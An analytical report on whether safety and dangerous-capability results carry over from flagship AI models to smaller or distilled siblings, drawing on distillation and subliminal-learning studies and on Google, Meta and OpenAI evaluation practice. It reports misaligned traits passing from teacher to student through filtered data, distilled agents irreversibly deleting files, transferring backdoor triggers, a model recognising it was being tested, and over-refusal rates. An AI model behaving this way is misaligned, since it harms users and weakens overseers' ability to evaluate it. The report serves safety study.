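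After this repair, attack success rates in the database experiments ranged from 0.4% to 28.4%, depending on the model and the prompt template. With the models' native chat templates, the students came close to their safety teachers. Llama-2-7B had a rate of about 2%, compared with 1.7% for its teacher, and Gemma-2-9B about 5%, compared with 2.4%. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate, 28.4% under a plain template, slightly below its teacher's 29.6%. Under that template, Llama-2-7B did worse than its teacher, with a rate of up to 28.3% compared with 18.6%.

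On-policy distillation normally means that the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student gets corrections on the kinds of answer it tends to give. Guo and colleagues use the term more loosely, since they compute their loss over a fixed set of examples. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the stricter version, fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and matching the teacher's probabilities on that text. They started with models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. With an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the models nearly back to their original behaviour, even though the training prompts had no particular connection with safety.

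In these successes, unlike in the failures, the teacher was an undamaged version of the student, with the same architecture and very similar weights. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the training data also contained the harmful prompts on which the student needed correction. A flagship and a much smaller sibling don't share weights in this way. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, which studied language and image classifiers, also found that resistance to misleading patterns in the data passed effectively from teacher to student when the two had similar numbers of parameters. So a developer has better grounds for expecting safety training to carry over when it uses distillation to repair a damaged flagship than when it distils the flagship into a small sibling.

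### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up traits that have no visible connection with the training data, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In the best-known example, summarized by Askin and colleagues, a teacher that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to prefer owls too. Students of a misaligned teacher became misaligned after training on its numbers, code or written reasoning. The researchers had filtered the data to remove references to the trait.

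The effect was reliable mainly when teacher and student had started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation, of which a simplified version runs as follows. Let θ₀ be the parameters from which both models start, and let the teacher's parameters be θ₀ + δ, where the small change δ contains the trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its parameters change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from those of the starting model by about Jδ. Suppose the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its parameters change by

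Δ = η · JᵀJδ

The inner product of this change with δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

δ · Δ = η · ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative for any input. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, and the teacher's direction includes the preference for owls. If the student starts from different parameters, δ has no particular meaning in its network and the argument no longer applies.

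*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a single step from a shared starting point. Real training takes many steps, during which the student moves away from that point. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the owl experiments can't distinguish a student that has developed a preference for owls from one that is merely more likely to bring them up.

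Later work has weakened the condition that teacher and student must share a starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the training data separately. They had teachers with a favourite animal write number sequences, then trained students on those sequences under many different settings. For each combination, they counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far these students exceeded their own controls.

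| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

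Every combination produced more successes than chance would explain, so a shared starting point is not necessary, but it makes a very large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to need long training that damaged the student's command of language, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

The results differed when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. The students wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. Students built on the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is partly because a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and the student learns from those probabilities even if the word never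 appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply. Filtering the text would not have helped prevent the transfer, and a developer that distils its own flagship can use probabilities in the same way.

Transfer also depended on model size. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. If larger models behave similarly, a small sibling may acquire less from a flagship than the experiments with identical models suggest.

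Researchers still disagree about what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as close to a random network, whose output contains patterns that only a model with the same internal structure can pick up. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in some earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how a student may also acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a developer who tests only for the flagship's known faults could miss what the sibling has learned.

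### Unsafe behaviour from harmless data

Weakened refusals can pass to a student in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher's lost safety its student picks up. They weakened refusals in two chat models by subtracting a pattern associated with refusing from the models' internal activity, and they varied the strength of the subtraction. Each weakened model then answered harmless prompts, and the researchers trained an intact copy of the same model on the answers. They trained a control student on answers from the unweakened teacher.

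They defined the transfer ratio τ from the jailbreak success rates of the four models involved:

τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

A ratio of 0 means the student picked up none of the damage, and 1 means it picked up all of it. The table leaves out the weakest setting, where the teachers had barely changed and the ratio means little.

| Strength of weakening | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B τ | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Llama-2-7B τ |
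|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

The Llama student's failure rate stayed low until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, then rose abruptly. The Qwen student's failure rate rose steadily along with its teacher's. With only 100 test prompts the figures are rough (the 60% could be anything from about 50% to 69%), but the difference between the two families is large. When the Llama teacher failed on 45% of prompts, its student failed on 5%, so the teacher's result would have greatly overstated the student's failure rate. To estimate a sibling's refusals from the flagship's, a developer would have to know the ratio between them for its own models, and the only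 way to learn that ratio is to test the sibling.

How much misalignment a student picks up also depends on the distillation method and the training prompts. Askin and colleagues trained students of misaligned teachers on harmless prompts, and where the teacher wrote the answers, they removed any that looked misaligned. In their Llama-3.1-8B experiments, the teachers gave misaligned answers to 83% of test prompts on average, compared with 7% for the original model. The rate was 58% for students trained on the teacher's text, 67% for students trained on-policy, and 72% for students trained to match the teacher's probabilities. When the training prompts were mathematics problems, the three rates were between 24% and 32%, despite more than six times as many examples. The students stayed below their teachers' rates, but all of them had started from the same model as the teacher, which favours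 subliminal learning.

Models that act on a computer can also pick up dangerous habits. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts readily. The teacher then carried out 400 safe tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers discarded every record that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They trained students on the remaining records, then tested them on ambiguous tasks where archiving or reporting would also have been reasonable, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

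The students chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials, against 1.2% for the original model, though three training runs with the same recipe gave results from 9% to 60%. Some of the increase was a general effect of distillation, because it also appeared in students whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. That general effect vanished when the students could investigate before acting, but the effect of the destructive teacher remained. Its students irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of these longer trials, against 6% for the original model. Distillation also transferred the habit between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, in both directions, and raised the rate of destructive choices by 13 to 15 percentage points.

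*Imprinting* found that even correct answers to science questions can carry a tendency from one developer's model to another's. Two of its teachers were versions of Qwen3-32B that refused harmful requests about equally often, but one was more willing to accept harm to people. When students had to choose between human welfare and an operational goal, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the more cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

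The two teachers would have chosen different next words at only about 2% of positions in these answers. Excluding those positions from training narrowed the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to under 10, and between the Qwen students from 28 to 20. Neither paraphrasing the answers with another model nor later preference optimization removed the effect. With teachers made from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and for Granite it almost disappeared.

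In *Imprinting*, standard refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the two teachers' students. A developer that tested a sibling only for refusals would therefore have missed a large change in how it weighed harm to people. A propensity evaluation would have caught the change only if it posed this kind of choice.

Hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only when a particular input appears, mostly don't transfer to the student, but *Pay Attention to the Triggers* shows that some can.

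### Abilities that stay behind

Distillation can also leave out an ability that remains hidden in the teacher. Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular ability from a model, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. It usually only hides the ability, and a little further training on the right material brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether a student distilled from such a model would also have the hidden ability.

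The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, then used three different methods to make it unlearn Korean. They then trained a student, a model of the same design that started with random weights, to match the unlearned model's probabilities. When they trained both models on Korean, the unlearned teacher recovered quickly. The student learned much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never encountered Korean. The researchers got similar results with arithmetic, where they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction, although one of the unlearning methods worked less well there.

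An accompanying experiment shows why the random weights mattered. The researchers trained a model that had learned Korean to match the outputs of a model never trained on the language. The match was almost perfect, yet the model relearned Korean quickly. A model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean slowly. Two models can therefore pass the same tests but differ greatly in what an attacker could get out of them with some fine-tuning.

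If a developer unlearns a dangerous ability in its flagship and then distils a sibling from scratch, the sibling may therefore be harder to misuse than the flagship. But a pruned sibling, which starts with the flagship's weights, may keep the hidden ability. A sibling could also learn the ability from ordinary pretraining text if the developer trains it on the text itself as well as on the teacher's probabilities. Lee and colleagues also tested a variant that needs less compute, in which the student starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. Adding more noise made the student more resistant to relearning but increased the compute needed for training.

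For capability evaluations, the result supports the ceiling argument, because the student had no more of the removed ability than its teacher. It also makes the flagship a poor guide to a sibling's hidden abilities. If evaluators recover a dangerous skill by fine-tuning the flagship, the sibling may still lack it.

### From small experiments to commercial siblings

None of these experiments reproduces a large developer's use of distillation during pretraining, such as Meta's for its smallest Llama 3.2 models. Most researchers started with an already trained open chat model, usually of no more than 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of examples. Lee and colleagues came closest because they trained students from random weights, but those students were tiny and the main experiments concerned Korean and arithmetic.

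It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Light fine-tuning leaves a student close to where it started, so much longer distillation might pass on more of the teacher's behaviour, good and bad. But a narrow set of examples probably erodes existing refusals more than a broad mixture would, and a commercial developer can repair some of the damage with further safety training. The faults in the teachers were also strong and deliberate, whereas a released flagship's faults are likely to be rarer. The Llama-2 results suggest that a moderately faulty teacher can leave a student unaffected.

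The experiments also mostly test refusals and tendencies. They offer little evidence for or against the ceiling argument's assumption that a distilled sibling cannot outperform its flagship at a dangerous task.

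## Developers that let the larger model's results stand for the smaller one

Meta did not repeat its weapons tests on the two small language models it released in September 2024, which have 1 and 3 billion parameters. It had already tested the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to see whether they could help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. In the model card for the new family, Llama 3.2, Meta called the two small models less capable derivatives of Llama 3.1 and wrote that it had determined the earlier testing also applied to them. It was more tentative about cyber attacks, writing that it "broadly" believed its tests of the 405-billion-parameter model carried over.

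This is the ceiling argument, and its premise that the sibling is weaker is about as safe here as it can be, because the larger of the two small models has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the smallest model that Meta tested for weapons uplift. One of the tested models, with 70 billion parameters, was also a teacher of both small ones, though the argument doesn't depend on this. The main gap in the argument is that Meta publishes the weights, so anyone can fine-tune a small model on one narrow dangerous skill. Testing an unmodified larger model doesn't establish an upper limit on what the fine-tuned model can do.

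Meta did not extend the argument to refusals. It warned developers that systems built on smaller models balance safety and helpfulness differently from systems built on larger ones.

### Gemini 3: from a weaker sibling to a stronger one

Google has applied a larger model's safety evaluation results to smaller models across most of the Gemini 3 family. Pro models are the largest, Flash models are cheaper, and Flash-Lite models are the cheapest. The smaller models improved so fast that Google's original reason for reusing results soon no longer applied.

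The practice comes partly from how Google reports safety. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report once per model family. Fortune reported one expert's worry that Google might then publish no separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the base model.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives the full assessment for Gemini 3. Google ran its whole set of "early warning evaluations", which test for specific dangerous abilities, and found that 3 Pro reached no capability threshold. The model came closest in cybersecurity, where it reached the alert threshold. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set and none of 13 in a newer one.

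A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relied on those results for 3 Flash because 3 Flash was less capable. The gap in ability was wide when Google relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results for 3.1 Flash-Lite in March 2026. Google DeepMind reported that Flash-Lite scored 16.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 44.4%.

By May, Google could no longer call its new Flash model less capable without qualification, and it acknowledged in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) that the model "excels at agents and coding". Its new reason for relying on 3.1 Pro's results was that 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety" compared with that model. It gave the same reason in nearly the same words two months later in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*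 (2026). The scores below come from those two cards.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software projects | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional knowledge work (Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
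| MRCR v2, 128k | Finding details in long texts | 84.9% | 77.3% | 91.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 44.4% | 40.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 77.1% | 72.1% | – |

In May, 3.5 Flash led 3.1 Pro on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, but trailed it on academic reasoning, puzzles and long texts. Some of its leads were small. On Terminal-bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Google listed 3.5 Flash at 76.2% and 3.1 Pro at 70.3%. According to the notes on method from Google DeepMind (2026), however, Google ran only the Flash models itself and took the other scores from a public leaderboard. In July it listed 3.1 Pro at 73.8%, which cuts the lead from 5.9 points to 2.4.

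In July, 3.6 Flash led 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in its card, sometimes by very large margins. One gap was 456 Elo points, which on the usual scale means that judges would prefer 3.6 Flash's work about 93% of the time. Google left Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 out of the July comparison, so 3.1 Pro may still have been ahead on those. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with Google's statement in the same card that 3.1 Pro was its most generally capable model.

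Google had no newer large model to use as a reference. *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company launched 3.6 Flash on 21 July while its planned flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was still delayed. The reference model, 3.1 Pro, was therefore five months old, and even the cheapest new sibling, 3.5 Flash-Lite, had partly caught up with it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), Flash-Lite equals 3.1 Pro's 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, and has a GDPval-AA v2 rating of 1140, compared with 965 for 3.1 Pro. It remained far behind 3.1 Pro on Terminal-bench, at 54.0%. Google relied on 3.1 Pro's results for Flash-Lite too.

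### The safety buffer

The ceiling argument does not cover a sibling that outperforms the reference model in some respects. Google's case for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash makes more sense given a different argument in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which treats the distance between an alert threshold and its capability threshold as a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the capability threshold.

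Let *r* be the reference model's ability in some risk domain, *A* the alert threshold and *C* the capability threshold. A newer model whose ability exceeds the reference model's by *g* is below the capability threshold if

r + g < C

Since *r* is less than *A*, this holds whenever *g* is no larger than *C* − *A*. The newer model may be better than the reference model, but not by too much. Ability in these domains has no single scale, so in practice Google has to judge whether *g* is small enough.

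In cybersecurity, 3.1 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, so Google had no buffer left to rely on. It therefore ran additional cyber tests directly on 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash and found both below the capability threshold, though it published no scores from those tests. Google reported no such tests for 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its case for that model depends more on the model being weaker.

Google's reasoning is also plausible for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. 3.1 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold, and skill at long software projects adds little to what a model knows about growing a pathogen. Humanity's Last Exam is a closer proxy for that knowledge, and 3.5 Flash did worse on it than 3.1 Pro. There is no comparable published figure for 3.6 Flash.

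The reasoning is weakest for AI research, where the framework has thresholds for models that greatly speed up AI development or can replace whole research teams. A rise from 42.6% to 63.9% on a machine-learning engineering benchmark is a gain in a skill that AI research depends on. Google's February tests are somewhat reassuring, because 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold even though its human-normalized score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was 1.27, up from 1.04 for 3 Pro. The thresholds are also very demanding, and a model can be good at engineering exercises without coming near them. But Google did not publish a RE-Bench score for 3.6 Flash, which would have been more direct evidence.

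Price also matters, because Google assesses cybersecurity risk by estimating how far a model would reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. When Google included the cost of running the model, 3.1 Pro did considerably worse in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on each problem, than without it. By the same logic, a sibling as skilled as 3.1 Pro but cheaper to run would be closer to the cyber threshold. In July, output from 3.6 Flash cost $7.50 per million tokens, compared with $12 for 3.1 Pro, and by August an introductory offer had halved Flash's price to $3.75.

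On the day it launched 3.6 Flash, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version built for finding security flaws. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that it "significantly surpassed" the ordinary 3.5 and 3.6 Flash models at finding serious vulnerabilities in complex software such as Chrome and Safari. An agent that called it up to five times per report also performed competitively against much larger models on CyberGym, another test of this skill. The cyber results of a larger general model or the ordinary 3.5 Flash could not have served as an upper limit on this specialized sibling's capabilities.

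### When Google's framework calls for a new assessment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, took effect in April, before the release of 3.5 Flash. Google commits itself in it to a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions of the same model, it repeats the assessment only if two conditions hold:

1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.
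2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

Google DeepMind's 3 Pro report of November 2025 described a rule with only the first condition. Under that rule, the jump from 12% to 49% on DeepSWE would have been a strong reason to test 3.6 Flash in full. Under the newer rule, Google can acknowledge the jump and still decide it does not affect the risks.

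This is somewhat circular, because Google's main example of an increase that would undermine its justification is a new version reaching a capability threshold that the old one had not, which is what the full assessment is supposed to find out. Google gets around this by screening new versions with general benchmarks and, where it sees fit, lighter forms of the early warning evaluations. The screening also considers a model's size and provenance. A small sibling derived from a tested model may therefore not get a full assessment, although the framework doesn't make that automatic.

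The two-part test also applies only to versions of the same model. Google treats two models as the same if their base capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run", a definition that does not mention distillation. A student trained from random weights has its own training run but gets much of its ability from its teacher, so it seems possible to read the definition as treating the two as the same model or as different models.

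Google's cards do not make clear which reading applies to Flash. Google describes 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro as both based on 3 Pro, and each later Flash model as based on the Flash model before it. By this description, 3.1 Pro, the reference model for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, is not their ancestor, and they are related to it only through 3 Pro. If that relationship makes them versions of one model, the two-part test was the right one.

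If Flash instead has its own foundational training run, the assessment it needs depends on whether it counts as a frontier model. Google defines frontier models partly as those whose general capabilities are close to or above those of its other models. 3.6 Flash fits that description on the July figures, so it would have needed a full assessment before release. For models behind the frontier, Google says only that it "may" check whether an assessment is needed. Google makes these classifications itself, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review that welcomed the update overall, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

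### What a direct test of a Flash model found

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August (*Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*), about three weeks after 3.6 Flash, and gave it a full assessment of its own. 3.7 Flash scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, nearly 17 points above 3.6 Flash. That was a smaller gain than the 37 points by which 3.6 Flash had beaten 3.1 Pro, yet Google had not fully assessed 3.6 Flash. The card does not explain why Google tested 3.7 Flash in full. The timing may be the reason, because Google says it evaluates models at fixed intervals as well as after big jumps in capability, and six months had passed since it tested 3.1 Pro.

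Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports what Google found when it tested a sibling instead of inferring its abilities from 3.1 Pro. The results allow a rare check on the earlier practice.

| Risk domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
| Cyber attacks | Alert threshold reached | Alert threshold reached |
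| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| AI research | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Below the alert threshold | Below the tracked level; stealth similar to 3.1 Pro, situational awareness stronger |

3.7 Flash reached no capability threshold, so the conclusion Google had been drawing from 3.1 Pro would have been correct for this model too. The result also gives better support, after the fact, to the conclusion about 3.6 Flash. 3.7 Flash beats 3.6 Flash on nearly every benchmark in the card, including two of biology research, which suggests that the older model would not reach a threshold either.

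Some of the experts who attacked 3.7 Flash obtained accurate and usable information for every step of both CBRN scenarios they tried, which was new for the Gemini 3 family. Google still classified the model as below the capability threshold because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. In February, Google had found that 3.1 Pro could give highly accurate and actionable information, but that its instructions for the critical stages were not complete enough.

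The cause could be a real gain in the model's ability, better red-teaming, or a change in the standard. Google has changed this standard before. Under an older version of the framework, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold. After Google revised the framework in September 2025 to focus more on real-world harm, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold. Outsiders cannot distinguish between these explanations without results for 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash on the same tests.

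They also cannot tell whether 3.6 Flash had already reached the CBRN alert threshold when Google released it, because a stronger model's reaching a threshold does not show that a weaker one has. If it had, missing this probably made little practical difference. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must examine how close it is to the capability threshold and draw up a response, which usually means stronger safeguards, and Google had already strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards on 3.6 Flash. But a developer that infers a sibling's result from an older model will learn late that the sibling has reached an alert threshold.

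The flagship's results would have understated 3.7 Flash's situational awareness, which is its ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances. 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges in this area. 3.1 Pro did better, succeeding almost every time on three that no earlier model had solved consistently. 3.7 Flash was stronger still. Google found that it correctly recognized it was in a test environment but could not get around the restrictions there. A cheaper sibling may therefore need closer scrutiny for evaluation awareness than an older flagship did.

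Some of the August results had no counterpart for 3.1 Pro. In April, Google added "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. Google had assessed 3.1 Pro in February, before these levels existed, and in the cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash it made claims only about the older, higher thresholds. In August, it concluded that 3.7 Flash had reached neither of the new levels.

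The two CBRN findings seem to conflict. Google ruled out the lower, tracked level partly because 3.7 Flash lacked the depth to complete "priority harm journeys", but it placed the model at the alert threshold for the higher level because some experts did get usable information for a full journey. The findings may refer to different scenarios, but the apparent conflict still shows how much the result that a later sibling inherits depends on judgement.

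That detail was not available on release day. When Google DeepMind first published the card, the company said the full framework report would follow shortly.

### Relying on one sibling for the next

In September, Google went back to reusing results, with a new reference model, 3.7 Flash, which is not a flagship. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), 3.8 Flash had no material gains over 3.7 Flash in the framework's risk domains and was therefore unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level. This comparison is in some ways better than the one with 3.1 Pro, because 3.7 Flash was only a month old and Google names it as the model on which 3.8 Flash is based.

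But the safety buffer was thinner, because 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for both CBRN weapons and cyber attacks. Google could no longer assume that a somewhat better successor would be safe in either domain. When 3.1 Pro had used up its buffer in cybersecurity, Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 and 3.6 Flash. It reported no extra tests for 3.8 Flash in either domain. It may have run lighter ones as part of its screening, but its published case relies on the statement that 3.8 Flash had not materially improved in these domains.

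### Content safety

For ordinary safeguards, however, Google tested every Flash model directly. It used automated tests and human red-teaming to look for breaches of its content policies, and compared the automated scores with the previous Flash model's, not Pro's. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and lower is better in all three columns. Unjustified refusals are refusals of borderline requests that the model could have answered safely.

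| Model | Compared with | Unsafe text | Unsafe text, multilingual | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

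The last row is the most informative about transfer. 3.8 Flash came out a month after 3.7 Flash, the model it is based on, and by Google's account was no more dangerous in any of the framework's domains. Yet its multilingual safety score was 5.4 points worse, though its score on the main text test hardly changed. Google called the regression slight, and its reviewers found that the failures they checked were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Still, Google would have missed the change if it had let 3.7 Flash's content-safety results stand for 3.8 Flash, as it did for dangerous capabilities.

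These figures can't show whether a Flash model is as well protected as its flagship. Google publishes the differences without the underlying rates, so an increase of 5.4 points could mean a rise from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. The differences also can't be added up across cards, because Google changes the tests over time and warns against comparing results from different cards. Only the human red-teaming regularly includes a comparison with a larger model. From 3.5 Flash onward, specialists looked for problems outside Google's strict policies, compared the Flash models with 3.1 Pro, and found no egregious concerns.

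None of the Flash cards gives a jailbreak success rate or a test of whether the model deceives its users or cheats at tasks. Google didn't carry over Pro's results in those areas either.

### Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers much more about the company's next flagship, in more than ninety pages. Besides the framework's capability thresholds, it covers resistance to jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, and whether the model knew it was being tested or deliberately underperformed in the CBRN evaluations. It also includes an alignment assessment, which covers cheating and overstepping instructions.

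A cheaper sibling, Gemini 4 Neon, followed on 18 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as offering "frontier-level intelligence" for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. If that description is accurate, Neon meets the general-capabilities part of Google's definition of a frontier model. Whether the framework then calls for a full assessment depends on whether Neon's abilities come mainly from Argon's training run or its own.

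## OpenAI's side-by-side tests of large and small siblings

OpenAI often runs the same tests on a flagship and its smaller siblings and publishes the scores together, so readers can check how well one model's results would have predicted another's. An early example is its April 2025 system card for two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. One of the tests, PersonQA, asks questions about people that tend to produce hallucinations, false statements a model presents as fact. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI had expected the smaller model to do worse because it knows less about the world. But o3 also did worse than the older o1, whose rate was 16%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false.

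The July 2026 card for the GPT-5.6 family allows a much fuller comparison. Sol was the flagship, Terra was cheaper, and Luna was the cheapest. Box, a cloud storage company, describes Terra as roughly equivalent to the "mini" models in earlier GPT-5 families. OpenAI calls Terra and Luna smaller than Sol but does not say it distilled either, so the scores are evidence about siblings but not about distillation.

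### High for all three, Critical tests for Sol

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model that reaches High in a category needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development too. In biology, a High model can give a novice meaningful help with a known severe threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

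OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology and cybersecurity, the first time it had given smaller members of a model family that rating in any category. It ran its tests for High on all three models. The biology tests were four sets of questions about laboratory work, with thresholds based on human experts' performance. Scores exceeded the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treated the models as High as a precaution.

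OpenAI tested only Sol for Critical capability in cybersecurity. The main test, VulnLMP, gives a model the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and lets it search for flaws for days, following many leads at once. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control over a program's memory or behaviour, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical and extended this conclusion to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on proxy tests, such as its set of 63 capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, in which the model must recover hidden text.

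This is the ceiling argument again. The evidence that Terra and Luna are weaker than Sol at hacking is fairly good. The three models ranked in the same order on the capture-the-flag set and on ExploitGym, where a model must turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. VulnLMP was also a serious attempt to find the most that Sol could do.

The proxies leave out part of what VulnLMP measures. Sol fell short mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into controlled attacks. Capture-the-flag puzzles test the judgment of leads much less, because they always have a solution. Terra and Luna would probably be worse than Sol at judging leads too, but their puzzle scores don't establish this.

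OpenAI compares the models' success on ExploitGym by the number of tokens they write, not by cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.6 Luna is likely to be smaller for the same money than for the same number of tokens, because an attacker could buy almost seventeen Luna tokens for the price of one Sol token. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), the promotional price of a million output tokens was $20 for Sol and $1.20 for Luna.

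The case is less complete in biology, where OpenAI gives results for only one of the three siblings, Sol, on the three tests it reports for Critical. All three tests were designed to measure skill at engineering proteins or DNA.

| Test for Critical in biology | Sol | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a viral shell will assemble properly (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.600 |
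| Picking the one protein in five that binds to its target | 7.6% | 30% |
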